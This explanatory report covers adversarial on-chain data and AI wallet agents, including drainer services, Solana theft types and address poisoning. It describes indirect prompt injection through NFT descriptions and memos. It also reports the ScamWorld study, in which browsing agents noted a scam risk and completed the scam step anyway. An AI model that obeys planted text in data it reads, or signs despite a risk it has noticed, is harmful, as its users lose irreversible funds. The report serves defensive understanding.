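# Adversarial On-Chain Data and Autonomous Agents

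## What do agents read on a blockchain, and who can write it?

A public blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep together, with no bank or company in charge. Anyone can read all of it, and anyone who pays a fee can add to it. Besides balances and payments, it holds programs, token names, links to pictures and short messages. Strangers wrote much of this, and nobody checked it. Thieves have long used this openness to deceive people, for instance by giving a worthless token the name of a valuable one.

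Developers now connect language models to blockchains. A wallet agent is a system in which a language model reads information, chooses actions, and can propose or sign blockchain transactions. Some of what it reads is on-chain data: balances, transfer records, contract code, and the names and links that contracts return. Whether older attacks on language models also work on a wallet agent depends first on who wrote each piece of that data. The details below come mostly from Ethereum, the best-documented chain for this purpose, and other chains differ in some details.

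### Accounts, contracts and signatures

Ethereum has two kinds of account, both with 42-character addresses. A private key, which is a long secret number, controls a user account, and opening one costs nothing. A contract account has no key and is controlled by code. Coins never leave the ledger. *Ethereum accounts*, a guide on the Ethereum project's website, points out that the owner holds the key that can move them, not the coins. A wallet is just an application for using an account.

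A transaction is a signed instruction from a user account that changes the ledger. It specifies the recipient, the amount of ether (Ethereum's own currency) and a limit on fees, and it can include arbitrary data. If the recipient is a contract, the first four bytes of that data select the function to run and the rest supplies its inputs. People cannot read these bytes unaided, so they often sign without knowing what a transaction will do. *Transactions*, another guide in the same series, calls this weakness blind signing. Reading from a contract requires no signature or fee.

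Smart contracts are programs that live at an address on the chain. Anyone who can write one and pay the deployment fee can deploy it, according to *Introduction to smart contracts*. Nobody can edit the code afterwards, but the behaviour at an address can still change. Many contracts sit behind a proxy, a small contract that forwards every call to another contract, and an administrator can point the proxy to a different one. ARB, the legitimate governance token of the Arbitrum network, uses a proxy, according to the tutorial *Some tricks used by scam tokens and how to detect them*.

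A token is a contract that records who owns how much of something. *ERC-20* (Vogelsteller and Buterin, 2015) defines the functions that an ordinary Ethereum token should offer so that any wallet can work with any token. Each unit of a non-fungible token (NFT) is distinct. The main NFT standard, ERC-721 (Ethereum Improvement Proposals), identifies an NFT by its contract's address together with its number within that contract.

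Owners often want a contract to move tokens for them, for example to carry out a trade. To allow this, they grant an approval, which is a permission recorded on the chain that lets another address move a given token out of their wallet. Under ERC-20, the approved address can withdraw repeatedly, up to the approved amount. The NFT standard also has a broader approval that lets an operator move every NFT the owner holds in one contract, including any that arrive later. An approval remains in force after the transaction it was granted for. *I was scammed or lost funds* warns that someone who approved a malicious contract can keep losing tokens after the original scam until they revoke the approval.

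A token owner can also grant an approval without sending a transaction. *ERC-2612* (Lundfall, 2020) specifies the permit signature, a signed message that sets the allowance once somebody submits it to the token contract. Anybody may submit it, so the owner needs no ether for the fee. The signer can choose a deadline so distant that the permission effectively never expires. Until someone submits the message, the chain holds no trace of it. Wallet drainers, the software that thieves rent to empty wallets, are built to collect such signatures.

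Mistakes on a blockchain are hard to repair because no central authority can reverse a transaction. The network treats a payment as final a few minutes after it enters the ledger, and *Transactions* puts the cost of undoing a final block at many billions of dollars. An exchange can sometimes freeze stolen funds that are sent to one of its accounts. Otherwise, the victim has to rely on the recipient to return them.

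### Who controls each field

When a wallet queries a token contract for its symbol and receives "ARB", the network guarantees only that the contract code at that address returned those three letters. Every computer that runs the same code on the same ledger gets the same result. This doesn't establish whether the token has anything to do with Arbitrum, and cryptography further down the stack can't establish it either.

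A token contract's creator chooses its name and symbol. The token standard makes both optional and does not require them to be unique, and the NFT standard states that any contract may reuse another's name and symbol. They can also change later if the creator put the contract behind a proxy or wrote code that lets an owner update them. The contract's address is the only identifier that an impostor cannot copy, so *How to identify scam tokens* advises buyers to get the address from the organisation that issued the token.

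**Balances.** A token balance is a number reported by the token's own contract, which can invent it. In 2023, the creators of wARB, a scam token that posed as a version of ARB, credited about 16% of its supply to the account that had deployed the real ARB. A block explorer, a website for browsing the ledger, correctly labelled that account as Arbitrum's, so it showed Arbitrum holding a token it had never asked for. The network itself keeps ether balances, so no contract can invent them.

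**Event logs.** A running contract can write short records called events to a log on the chain, and wallets and explorers build their transfer histories from them. Besu's *Events and logs*, part of the documentation for a program that runs an Ethereum node, explains that each log entry is tied to the address of the contract that emitted it. That link is reliable and the entry stays in the ledger, but the contract's code determines what the entry contains. wARB's code could log transfers from any account to any list of recipients without moving any tokens, and when the scammer's own account sent tokens, the log named Arbitrum's account as the sender. Legitimate token contracts also add noise, because ERC-20 requires them to log transfers of zero tokens like any others.

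**NFT links and the files behind them.** An NFT contract usually returns a link to a file that contains a name, a description and the address of an image. Whoever controls the contract decides where the link points, and whoever runs the server, possibly someone else, decides what it delivers. The standard expressly allows the link to change. *ERC-2477* (Sedlak, Entriken and Radomski, 2020) found that nearly every project it examined used ordinary web links, which guarantee neither that the content is right nor that it will stay the same. It proposed storing a fingerprint of the file on the chain, but the proposal has stalled. A creator can prevent changes by putting the whole file on the chain, or by using a link derived from the file's content, which breaks if the content changes. Neither method ensures that the description is true.

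Files can also become unavailable without an attack. In April 2025, the hosting company Cloudflare restricted access to the art for the CloneX NFTs, from a Nike subsidiary, as Speedrun Ethereum's *Mastering ERC721* recounts. All of the art was temporarily unavailable, though the tokens stayed on the chain.

**Published source code.** The chain stores a contract only as bytecode, its compiled form, which is close to unreadable. Developers may upload the source code to an explorer, which compiles it and checks the result against the bytecode. This check confirms what the program does, but comments and most names disappear in compilation, so somebody can alter them and still pass. The tutorial on scam tokens therefore goes too far when it concludes that nobody can publish the wrong source. Sourcify, a verification service, warns of misleading comments and adds that the first person to verify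 a contract supplies the version on display, whether or not it is authentic.

A stricter check uses the fingerprint of the source files that the compiler for Solidity, Ethereum's main contract language, normally appends to the bytecode. Changing one comment changes this fingerprint. Sourcify distinguishes contracts that match in full from those that match only in their working code, which have been more common. Even a full match establishes only that the deployer compiled the source with those comments, and the deployer may have lied in them.

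**Memos.** A sender who pays a user account can put text in the transaction's data field, because the field isn't needed to call a function. Solana, another large blockchain, has a dedicated memo program for attaching text. The sender alone chooses the text, which is permanent once the transaction is final, and the recipient cannot refuse or delete it.

**Name-service records.** Services such as the Ethereum Name Service let people use a readable name in place of an address. The owner of a name chooses which address it points to, can attach text such as a website or a short profile, and can change any of this at any time. A ".eth" name expires if its owner stops paying for it, and a stranger can then register it. So a name that pointed to the right recipient last month may point to someone else today. An account can also claim a name as its own, so careful software checks that the name points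 back to the account before displaying it.

**Unsolicited assets.** Addresses are public and receiving needs no consent, so anyone can send, or "airdrop", tokens or NFTs to any wallet. *Common token scams*, from the wallet company Phantom, describes senders who search the chain for holders of a popular token and send them look-alikes in bulk, or who put a link to a supposed reward in a token's name or metadata. Phantom tells its users that receiving a token does no harm by itself, and that the danger is in what they approve or sign afterwards. This is sound advice for a person with an ordinary wallet, but it needs testing for agents, which may start reading an asset as soon as it arrives.

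Few readers get their data directly from the chain, although everything above assumes that they do. Wallets and agents usually rely on a company that runs the nodes, and often on an indexer, a service that sorts the ledger into a searchable database and may add prices, spam warnings and labels. These additions can be very helpful, but they are the opinions of a business. The guide on scam tokens likewise describes the scam labels on the explorer Etherscan as useful evidence but not an authority.

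### From tool call to signature

Suppose a user asks a wallet agent to swap some ether for another token. A language model can only produce text, so the surrounding software gives it tools, which are functions it can request in a fixed format. If the model writes a request for the wallet's balances, for example, the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model uses to generate its next output. The model may make several such requests, such as looking up a price or a contract, before it writes a proposed transaction with a recipient, an amount and a function to call. Other software may then check the proposal or ask the user to confirm it. If it passes, a wallet component signs it with the private key and sends it to the network.

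*SoK* (Romandini, Mazzocca et al., 2025) places these steps in four layers: the application that takes the user's request, the agent that plans, the software that talks to the chain and handles signing, and the blockchain itself. It places checks on the plan in the agent layer, where ElizaOS, a widely used toolkit for building such agents, has components that score the risk of proposed trades and block those below a trust threshold. Any human approval comes one layer down, alongside signing. The model does not need to see the private key in this design, but anyone who can steer the model may still be able to get a signature from the wallet, which is usually enough to steal from it.

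How much a misled model can do depends on the authority its owner gave it. Romandini and colleagues sort agents by the kind of request they accept:

- Conversational agents answer questions about balances or prices and typically only read.
- Instruction-following agents turn an explicit order, such as a swap, into a transaction, often with a confirmation step.
- Goal-directed agents receive an aim, such as a better return on savings, and choose their own transactions over days or weeks. In 2025 the researchers still called this group largely experimental.

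*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 studies, systems and standards, divides the field by where the authority to act lies. Some agents only read and analyze data, some simulate or draft transactions, some act under delegated powers, some sign on their own, and some work together in groups. This division is useful for security because two agents given the same instruction may differ in whether a person sees the transaction before it is sent. A read-only agent can still do damage if its user believes a wrong answer and signs something because of it.

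Algithami also compares a blockchain with the services that agents more commonly use. If a weather service returns a wrong forecast, the agent can ask again and loses little. A signed transaction is final, and the blockchain environment is hostile by default because other people profit from an agent's errors.

This loop is weakest where the answer to a tool call becomes text in the model's context. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the description of a stranger's NFT as one long sequence of word fragments. Special markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the user's words more weight than a tool's answer, but no mechanism enforces this learned habit. A contract, by contrast, treats bytes in the position of an amount as an amount, whatever they spell, and they can never turn into a different function call. A language model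 has no such fixed positions, so a sentence in a description field can influence its next action just as a sentence from the user can. Algithami cites research on planted instructions as evidence of how fragile models are to crafted inputs, and notes that a hostile tool description might also manipulate an agent.

### Three routes to harm

On-chain data can hurt the owner of a wallet agent in three ways, and the remedies differ.

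In an **indirect prompt injection** attack, a model reads text as part of its task and follows instructions in that text as if the user had given them. The attacker needs a field that holds free text and an agent that reads it. Descriptions and memos have more room for such instructions than token symbols do.

**Deception by data** is an attack in which the model acts on a false record, label or claim rather than a planted instruction. For example, an agent might buy wARB because the real Arbitrum account appears to hold it. That agent is following its user's orders, not a command in the data, so training it to ignore such commands would not help. It needs a reason to doubt the record and an independent way to check it.

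**A state effect** is a change that comes from holding or interacting with an asset, such as a new permission or a hidden transfer rule, regardless of what the model believes. Some token contracts let people buy but block them from selling. wARB's owner could erase any holder's balance. Services outside the token's own contract can also attach consequences to holding it, as with the membership NFT in the theft from a wallet that the trading service Bankr had set up for the chatbot Grok.

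A single theft can combine these. For example, an agent might rely on a false label to sign an approval that stays in force long after someone corrects the label.

### A wallet listing, field by field

The following listing is invented and harmless. A user asks an agent what is in their wallet, and the agent's tools return three assets: some ether, a token with the symbol ARB, and an NFT that the user does not remember buying.

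| Asset | Field | Who wrote it | What a careful reader may infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ether | Balance: 1.5 | The network's own accounting | The account holds 1.5 ether and can spend it, less fees |
| Token | Contract address | The network's rules, at deployment | This is one particular contract; comparing the address with the one Arbitrum publishes will show whether it is the real token |
| Token | Name and symbol: "Arbitrum", "ARB" | The contract's creator | The contract returns these words |
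| Token | Balance: 200 | The contract's code | The contract currently reports 200 units; whether the user can sell them is unknown |
| Token | Value: $40 | The wallet's price service, from recent trades | Somebody traded near this price, perhaps in a market too small to absorb a sale |
| Token | History: received from "Arbitrum Foundation" | The contract wrote the record; an explorer wrote the label | The contract announced such a transfer; Arbitrum may have had no part in it |
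| NFT | Contract address and token number | The network's rules; the NFT's contract | Together they pick out this one NFT |
| NFT | Name and description: "Harbour Lights", "A harbour at night" | Whoever controls the link or the file behind it | The file contained these words when the tool fetched it |
| NFT | Image: boats under street lamps | Whoever controls the image file | The same address may show another picture tomorrow |
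| NFT | Memo: "Thank you for visiting our show" | The sender of the transaction | The sender chose to write this; the user may never have visited |

The price row deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Even a tiny purchase of wARB would have moved its price by more than 90%, because the pool of funds it traded against was almost empty. A wallet that multiplies the last price by the balance can therefore show a large value that nobody could cash in.

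A typical balance tool returns the first two columns and omits the third, so the model has to work out who wrote each field from what it knows about token standards. The ether balance and the stranger's memo look equally official in the model's context.

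## How do wallet drainers take assets from people?

A wallet drainer takes assets by getting the owner to sign, so it doesn't need to break any cryptography or find a bug in a contract. The contracts then run as written, and the ledger records a transfer that looks like any other.

### From lure to sweep

Check Point Research's *Inferno Drainer Reloaded* (2025) describes one such attack from beginning to end. In January 2025, visitors to a real crypto project's website clicked its invitation to a support group on the chat service Discord and landed on a server that belonged to attackers. Anyone can claim a custom Discord link once the server's owner stops paying for it, and attackers watch for crypto projects' expired links.

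On the attackers' server, a bot posed as Collab.Land, a popular service that checks whether a member owns a certain token before letting them into private channels. Two clicks took the victim to a copy of Collab.Land's website, which displayed their Discord name and picture. A banner at the top advised them to check the web address but gave the fake address as the one to look for. When they connected their wallet, the site sent it a signature request. No security warning appeared at any point. The real Collab.Land also asks for a harmless signature to prove ownership, so even experienced users had reason to expect the request. The project's maintainers fixed the link quickly and seem to have prevented large losses.

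Other thefts start differently but lead to the same request. Scam Sniffer's *Web3 Phishing Attacks*, a review of 2024 by a company that makes anti-phishing tools for wallets, lists hacked project accounts, airdrops, search and social media advertisements, and private messages among the usual lures. Thieves also exploit news events. Within days of the launch of the $TRUMP token in January 2025, customers of one drainer service were promoting a fake giveaway of the token.

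What the victim signs depends on which asset the thief wants. Ether has no approvals, so the site gets the victim to call a contract function that accepts a payment, named something like "claim" or "mint". For tokens and NFTs, the site usually asks for an approval, which lets the drainer's contract sweep many different assets in a single transaction. A permit signature gives the same access to tokens that support it. Researchers call these thefts on Ethereum payload-based transaction phishing, because the harm lies in the data that the victim signs. The category also includes signed orders that sell an NFT for next to nothing, and address poisoning, which plants a look-alike address in a wallet's history.

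Wallet drainers can also take assets without an approval or permit. In August 2024, one victim lost $55 million of the stablecoin DAI after signing away ownership of a proxy contract. Plain transfers made up about a fifth of the losses from thefts of at least $1 million in 2025. Regularly revoking old approvals does not protect against either method.

Blind signing makes these thefts easier, and *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) traces it to wallet signatures that were designed for computers to verify. Many wallets try to help by simulating the proposed transaction on a copy of the current chain state and showing the expected result.

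These aids can be fooled. *Wallet Probe* (Hu, He and Wang, 2025) tested 39 popular browser wallets and security add-ons and found that attackers could have abused all of them to steal from users. The researchers sent each one genuine, malicious and deliberately altered requests, used software to read what appeared on the screen, and compared that with what the transaction actually did. Developers had fixed 26 of the reported problems by the time the researchers wrote up their results. The test covered only what appeared on the screen, so it didn't measure how many users would have signed. Hu and colleagues also note that a simulation can be wrong if the outcome depends on something that changes before the transaction runs, such as the time. In the wallet design they describe, only transactions go through the simulator. A permit signature is a message, so the wallet checks its contents but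 shows no preview.

The largest loss from a misleading screen was the theft of more than 400,000 ether, worth about $1.5 billion, from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. The thieves did not use a drainer. According to Scam Sniffer, the hacking group Lazarus had broken into the computer of a developer at Safe{Wallet}, whose software Bybit used, and altered the screen on which Bybit's signers approved transactions. The signers unknowingly approved the theft with valid signatures.

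### Theft for rent

Most of the people who run these websites rent the drainer from an operator, who supplies website templates, the script and the contracts that receive the stolen assets. The renters, known as affiliates, find the victims. When a theft succeeds, a contract splits the proceeds automatically, so neither side has to trust the other with the money. BlockSec's *Understanding Profit Sharing in the Inferno Drainer* (2024) puts the operator's usual cut at 20% or 30%.

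Researchers at Zhejiang University and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence used that automatic split to trace the accounts involved. They began with known phishing addresses, followed the profit-sharing payments to further operators, affiliates and contracts, then repeated the search from those. BlockSec's *Inside Ethereum’s Shadow Economy* (2025) summarizes the results for March 2023 to April 2025. BlockSec is a security firm, and the study's lead author did part of the work as an intern there. The researchers found 56 operator accounts and 6,087 affiliate accounts, which had taken $135 million from 76,582 victims. Affiliates kept $111.9 million.

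Three services took almost 94% of the money: Inferno Drainer with $59.0 million, Angel Drainer with $53.1 million and Pink Drainer with $14.7 million. Inferno and Angel both gave affiliates a control panel that displayed earnings in real time, and both rewarded high earners. Inferno ranked affiliates by profit, with thresholds at $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million, and gave the top ranks better support. Angel handed out NFTs at random to high earners. Check Point Research's *The Rising Threat of Phishing Attacks with Crypto Drainers* traced Angel to an advertisement on a forum.

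Drainer services can keep running after their operators announce a closure. Inferno's operators said in November 2023 that they were shutting down, but The Record reported that the security firm Group-IB found the customer panel still running in mid-January 2024. Late in 2024, Inferno's operators again claimed to be leaving, and Angel took over the service. In May 2025, Check Point Research found contracts from September 2023 still in use and estimated that Inferno had taken at least $9 million from more than 30,000 wallets in the previous six months.

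Public trackers such as Etherscan had flagged only 10.8% of the addresses that the profit-sharing study linked to drainers. This matters for any person or program that relies on warning labels, because an address without one may just not have been reported yet.

### Why one signature can cost more on Solana

Thieves use the same lures on Solana as on Ethereum, but Solana's rules let them ask victims for different things. *SolPhishHunter* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes three such requests.

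A Solana transaction can hold many instructions, so a victim who signs once can lose several kinds of token as well as SOL, the chain's own currency. The researchers call this a single transaction with multiple transfers.

Solana also records an owner for every account, and a signed instruction can change that owner. A victim may therefore sign away the account itself. One instruction puts the wallet account under a program that the thief controls, and another makes the thief the owner of an account that holds tokens. An Ethereum approval is narrower because it covers one token or NFT collection, and the victim can revoke what remains of it.

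The remaining type is impersonation. Solana's official system accounts have recognisable addresses, some with a long run of ones. Thieves generate addresses with the same beginning or ending, which are the only parts many wallets display.

To count these thefts, Li and colleagues gathered 169 accounts that victims had reported or that the explorer Solscan had labelled as phishing. They downloaded the accounts' 262,719 transactions and searched them with fixed rules. One rule, for example, flags any transaction that contains more than two transfers and empties at least two token balances. The rules flagged 8,571 transactions, and the researchers judged 8,058 of them to be thefts. Most of the others moved money out of the thieves' own accounts or between them. As a check, the researchers ran the same rules on 274,705 transactions from 200 of Solana's richest accounts and got five false alarms.

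| Type of theft on Solana | Transactions | Total loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation of a system account | 3,449 | $75,702 | $22 |
| Several transfers in one transaction | 2,438 | $211,894 | $87 |
| Transfer of the account itself | 2,171 | $812,220 | $374 |

Account transfers were the rarest type but caused 74% of the losses. The total, about $1.1 million, is small because the researchers looked only at these three types, and only at accounts that somebody had already reported. They valued the tokens at later prices and counted everything in a transferred account as lost.

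The thefts clustered in the first half of 2024. Impersonation was most common at first, then multiple transfers, then account transfers. Li and colleagues attribute the shift to more careful users and better wallets, but a handful of thieves could also have produced it. A single account was involved in 1,639 of the multiple-transfer thefts, and every account transfer went to one of three programs.

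A signed Solana transaction normally expires after about a minute, but the chain has a feature that lets one stay valid for much longer. In the study, 14 of the transactions that the rules flagged used this feature. A victim who signs and sees nothing happen may therefore still be at risk.

Ethereum moved closer to Solana in 2025, when its Pectra upgrade let ordinary user accounts bundle several operations under one signature. Thieves quickly began using this feature, and two such thefts in August 2025 cost their victims $2.54 million.

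### How much do drainers steal?

Scam Sniffer has the longest series of yearly totals for stolen assets. It covers Ethereum and the chains that run the same kind of contracts, and it values assets at the time they were stolen.

| Year | Losses | Victims | Thefts of $1 million or more | Largest theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $295 million | 324,000 | 13 | $24.05 million |
| 2024 | $494 million | 332,000 | 30 | $55.48 million |
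| 2025 | $83.85 million | 106,106 | 11 | $6.5 million |

Losses fell by almost 80% in 2025 even when two 2024 thefts totaling $88 million are excluded. The company notes that losses rise when markets are busy. The worst quarter of 2025 was also when ether's price rose most. The company adds that some thieves may have switched to methods it does not track, such as stealing private keys.

The totals cover only thefts through drainer websites that the company could trace, so it describes them as a lower bound. They exclude all thefts on Solana, as well as thefts through hacked exchanges, flawed contracts and malware. The Bybit theft alone was worth about 17 times the whole 2025 figure. The "victims" are wallet addresses rather than people, and the 2025 count adds up twelve monthly counts, so it may include an address twice if thieves robbed it in two different months.

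Loss estimates also depend on method, and neither Scam Sniffer's figure nor the profit-sharing study's is a complete count. Scam Sniffer counted $494 million in 2024 alone, while the study found $135 million over more than two years. The study's total is probably lower because it included only money that passed through the splitting contracts it had identified, on one chain.

There is no comparable yearly total for 2026 yet, and the broader figures in circulation include thefts that didn't involve drainers. In January 2026, for example, a caller posing as a support agent persuaded one person to read out their recovery phrase, the list of words from which anyone can rebuild a wallet's private key. The anti-scam site PhishDestroy puts the loss at $284 million, or 71% of all cryptocurrency stolen that month. No drainer was involved, but the loss was more than three times what drainers took in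 all of 2025 by Scam Sniffer's count. Including it in a "phishing" total would make it look as if drainer activity had surged, which may not have happened.

None of these studies separates wallets operated by people from those operated by software. If drainers have already robbed some agents, the totals include those victims, but nobody can identify them.

### Which links would hold against an agent?

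The early steps exploit human weaknesses. The lure relies on trust in a brand or fear of missing a giveaway, and the copied website relies on familiarity. The request to sign relies on a screen that hides important details, and on a person who is in a hurry or expects to be asked. Once the request is signed, the signer's psychology no longer matters. The network checks that the signature is valid, and the drainer takes the assets whether the signer was a tired person, a careful one or a program.

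An agent's exposure to the lure depends mostly on its job. An agent that only carries out explicit swaps has no reason to open a Discord invitation, but one with a general instruction to look for good returns might search the web, read project announcements and follow links, which could expose it to the same advertisements and hijacked accounts that catch people. This is an inference, because the most relevant experiment began after the lure had worked.

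*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites as harmless local copies and gave ordinary tasks on them to browsing agents. The agents ran on six language models, mostly from their makers' cheaper lines. An agent counted as deceived if it took the final step of the scam, such as paying or granting access. Depending on the model, between 11% and 35% of the scams deceived the agent.

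The agents did far better on the 18 sites that most resemble a drainer's, which asked for a recovery phrase, a signature or a token approval. Four of the models never complied, and the other two did so once each. This is encouraging, but the agents browsed web pages and did not control a real wallet. The researchers also made sure that every site displayed a clear sign of fraud before the final step, and a good copy of Collab.Land might not. The study had no human comparison group, so it doesn't establish that agents do better than people.

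The same models went along with 28% of the scams that asked for money, compared with 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or wallet access. This could matter for drainers that take ether, since their request looks like a payment for a claim or a mint. An agent that would never reveal a recovery phrase might still send the ether. The experiment did not test this, so it remains a guess.

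In 220 of the 492 episodes in which an agent fell for a scam, it mentioned a specific risk on the site and then took the final step anyway. Agents that voiced a concern but went ahead most often cited the user's request, as if an order to buy something covered whatever terms the website added. Wu and colleagues then tried two changes to the instructions on three of the models. A one-sentence reminder that some websites are scams cut deception on payment tasks from 34% to 2%, though it also led agents to leave a few legitimate tasks undone. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference, which is worrying for developers who hope a model will take more care because blockchain transactions are final.

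An agent has its best chance of doing better than a person when it is asked to sign a transaction. Software can decode every call in full and list each asset that would leave, each approval and its limit, and each change of ownership. It can also compare whole addresses where a wallet displays only the ends. *DeepTx* (2025) describes a tool of this kind, which uses language models to analyse a transaction's purpose and risks before the user confirms it. An agent that decodes the raw transaction itself doesn't need the wallet's screen, so a doctored display like the one at Bybit need not mislead it. It loses that advantage if it relies on a summary from the website requesting the signature.

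Decoding a call can show that it lets a contract take all of a wallet's USDC, a popular dollar stablecoin, but not whether the contract's owner is honest. Legitimate trading services request approvals too, so the agent has to decide whether the contract has a good reason to access the token. Looking up a malicious contract's address will often turn up no warning, because nine in ten drainer addresses are unlabelled.

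A person may avoid losing money by hesitating before they confirm a transaction, but an agent that signs on its own won't pause unless its developer builds in a pause. Scammers use countdowns to rush people, but an agent acts quickly even without one. In the ScamWorld tests, deceived agents typically took the final step two actions after the decisive warning sign appeared, and only 13 of the 492 episodes included a visit to a page with terms, reviews or company details. When the researchers explicitly allowed two of the models to consult other websites, neither did so in 100 episodes.

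Thousands of wallets might run on the same model with the same instructions, so a page that fools one could fool many within minutes. By contrast, a drainer's affiliate has to persuade people one at a time, and people differ in what they notice. No published drainer study has measured whether wallets on the same model fail together. The ScamWorld results give a partial hint that models share blind spots, since 13 of the 363 websites deceived all six models, although 186 deceived none.

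An agent that nobody watches may leave a bad approval in place for weeks, while a person might notice a missing balance and revoke what is left. The agent could also review its approvals every hour, which few people would do. Whether it does depends on how the developer sets it up, not on the model. On Solana, even an hourly review may come too late, because a signature that transfers the account leaves the original owner with nothing to revoke.

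## Can false transfer records mislead an agent?

In address poisoning, an attacker places a look-alike address in a wallet's transfer history, and the victim copies it. Wallet drainers get victims to sign something harmful, but here the victim signs an ordinary payment that they meant to make, and it goes to the wrong recipient. The attacker deceives the victim using only data in the history, without any instructions.

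### How a stranger gets into a payment history

Ethereum addresses are too long to remember, so people often copy them from the list of their past transfers. Most software shortens the addresses in that list. *Address poisoning scams*, a help page from the popular wallet MetaMask, explains that people recognise an address by its first and last characters. Attackers generate addresses that match in those places, as they do with the fake system accounts on Solana. They watch the chain for payments and usually get the look-alike into the payer's history within 20 minutes.

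Tsuchiya, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Blockchain Address Poisoning*, a peer-reviewed study from the USENIX Security conference, describe three ways of doing this.

In a tiny transfer, the attacker uses a look-alike address to send the victim a small amount, usually under $3, of a token the victim has just paid to someone else, and the record of this transfer is completely accurate.

A zero-value transfer appears to go from the victim to the attacker's look-alike address. Moving someone else's tokens normally requires an approval, but popular token contracts let anyone transfer an amount of zero. The genuine contract then logs the victim as the sender. No balance changes, as *There Will Be Spam* (2026) points out, so a check of the wallet's balances would find nothing wrong. Tsuchiya and colleagues consider this type potentially more dangerous than a tiny transfer from the look-alike to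 the victim, because the victim seems to have paid the look-alike before.

The third type uses a counterfeit token, which can also be used to trap buyers. Like wARB's contract, the token's contract can log transfers that never happened. In this case, it logs one from the victim to the look-alike address for exactly the amount of the earlier real payment. The token's symbol may copy the real one exactly or replace a letter with a similar one from another alphabet.

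Simple filters catch some of these records. In December 2024, Tsuchiya and colleagues poisoned their own wallet on the live Ethereum network and checked what wallet apps and block explorers displayed. Trust Wallet and Phantom hid the zero-value and counterfeit transfers but showed the tiny transfer. MetaMask showed no token transfers at all. Most of the block explorers they tested hid zero-value transfers by default but missed tiny ones, although Etherscan was catching all three types by mid-January 2025.

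### How often does it work?

*The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (Dau, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest count for Ethereum. The study covers about 1.4 billion transactions from 1 November 2022 to 7 May 2025, along with transfers of the 100 most valuable tokens and of 55,064 counterfeits of them. It counts a transfer as poisoning if it passed between two user accounts, the target's and a stranger's, and the stranger's address shared at least its first three and last three characters with an address the target had already paid. Transfers of ether or genuine tokens also had to be worth no more than about $3.

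The researchers sorted the results by four features: the asset, the apparent direction, whether the amount was zero, and whether the look-alike account started the transaction itself or another account did. Some combinations are impossible, which leaves eleven subtypes. The last feature helps investigators trace who paid for an attack. The other three determine what a reader of the history sees.

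Researchers found 56,363,713 poisoning transfers. Two-thirds used counterfeit tokens, and nearly all of those appeared to go from the target to the look-alike account. Another 14.8 million used genuine tokens, and 82% of those had a value of zero. The remaining 3.9 million were ether payments, which always came from the look-alike account because only the holder of an account's key can send its ether.

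Dau and colleagues linked these to 4,209 mistaken payments worth about $166.31 million. Almost all of the money was in the 1,832 payments of at least $1,000, and two payments made up more than half of the total. One was a 2023 payment of $20 million in the stablecoin USDT, which its issuer, Tether, froze. The other was a May 2024 payment of 1,155 wrapped bitcoin (a token that tracks bitcoin's price), worth about $70 million. Tsuchiya and colleagues cite a news report that the thief returned it. Thieves therefore kept much less than the $166 million that people sent to look-alike addresses.

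The wrapped bitcoin case is also a warning about test payments. The victim first sent 0.05 ether to the right address, possibly as a test. Within minutes, the attacker added a record to the victim's history showing a transfer of 0.05 units of a fake token and an address with the same first four and last six characters as the right one. About an hour later, the victim sent the large payment to that address.

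In 29 of the 4,209 cases, the person paid from a wallet that the look-alike had never targeted. The look-alike had targeted another wallet that had paid the same recipient, so someone can pay a look-alike address even from a wallet with a clean history. The study can miss attacks that use less popular tokens or shorter matches, and it may include a few innocent pairs of similar addresses.

Tsuchiya and colleagues covered an earlier period and two chains, Ethereum and the cheaper Binance Smart Chain (BSC), but only payments in a few stablecoins pegged to the dollar. The last row below shows the number of poisoning transfers per theft.

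| | Tsuchiya and colleagues, Ethereum | Tsuchiya and colleagues, BSC | Dau and colleagues, Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2022 to June 2024 | July 2022 to June 2024 | November 2022 to May 2025 |
| Poisoning transfers | 17,365,954 | 252,703,515 | 56,363,713 |
| Successful thefts | 1,738 | 4,895 | 4,209 |
| Amount sent to look-alikes | $79.3 million | $4.5 million | $166.3 million |
| Poisoning transfers per theft | About 10,000 | About 52,000 | About 13,000 |

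The two Ethereum columns aren't independent, since the later dataset contains 93% of the earlier one's Ethereum records. They differ mainly because Dau and colleagues covered more months and more assets. The earlier study counted only stablecoins, so it left out the wrapped bitcoin payment, which accounts for about four-fifths of the difference in losses.

CyLab (2026), the security institute at the earlier study's university, gives that study's success rate as roughly one in 10,000. That is right for Ethereum, but the rate for both chains together is about one in 41,000. *Address Poisoning*, from the security company Blockaid, reports a far higher rate of about one in 200, based on 316,000 successes among 65.4 million attempts since January 2025. The gap probably comes from different definitions of an attempt or a success, so Blockaid's rate shouldn't be read as a fiftyfold rise.

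These rates count attempts, so they don't measure how likely a person who looks at a poisoned history is to copy the wrong address. Attackers target the same wallets repeatedly, and many targets may never look at the record or pay that recipient again. The share of targeted wallets that lost money was about one in 890 on Ethereum (1,502 of 1.33 million addresses) and about one in 4,000 on BSC. These figures still don't account for how often the owners went to their history for an address, which one would need to know to predict the results for an agent.

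Attackers can profit even when few of their attempts succeed. A poisoning transfer on Ethereum cost about a dollar and returned about $4.60 on average, while one on BSC cost about a cent and returned about 1.8 cents. Most of the large groups made a profit.

The attack has become cheaper since both studies ended. Etherscan's *Address Poisoning Attacks Are Rising on Ethereum* compares the 90 days before and after Fusaka, an upgrade that lowered Ethereum's fees on 3 December 2025. USDT transfers of less than a cent rose from 4.2 million to 29.9 million, while total daily transactions rose by about 30%. Some of these small transfers are legitimate, but Etherscan judges that a large portion are probably poisoning. Most wallets and explorers in the 2025 check failed to hide transfers of this type.

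One of the largest known losses came on 19 December 2025, when a monitoring system run by the Carnegie Mellon researchers detected a victim sending $50 million to a look-alike address in a single transaction, according to CyLab. That is more than seven times the largest drainer theft that Scam Sniffer recorded in 2025.

### What would an agent do with the same history?

A program that compares whole addresses can distinguish two that share only their first and last characters. A program that passes an address along unchanged also avoids typing errors, which cost people another $5.5 million in the data that Tsuchiya and colleagues examined.

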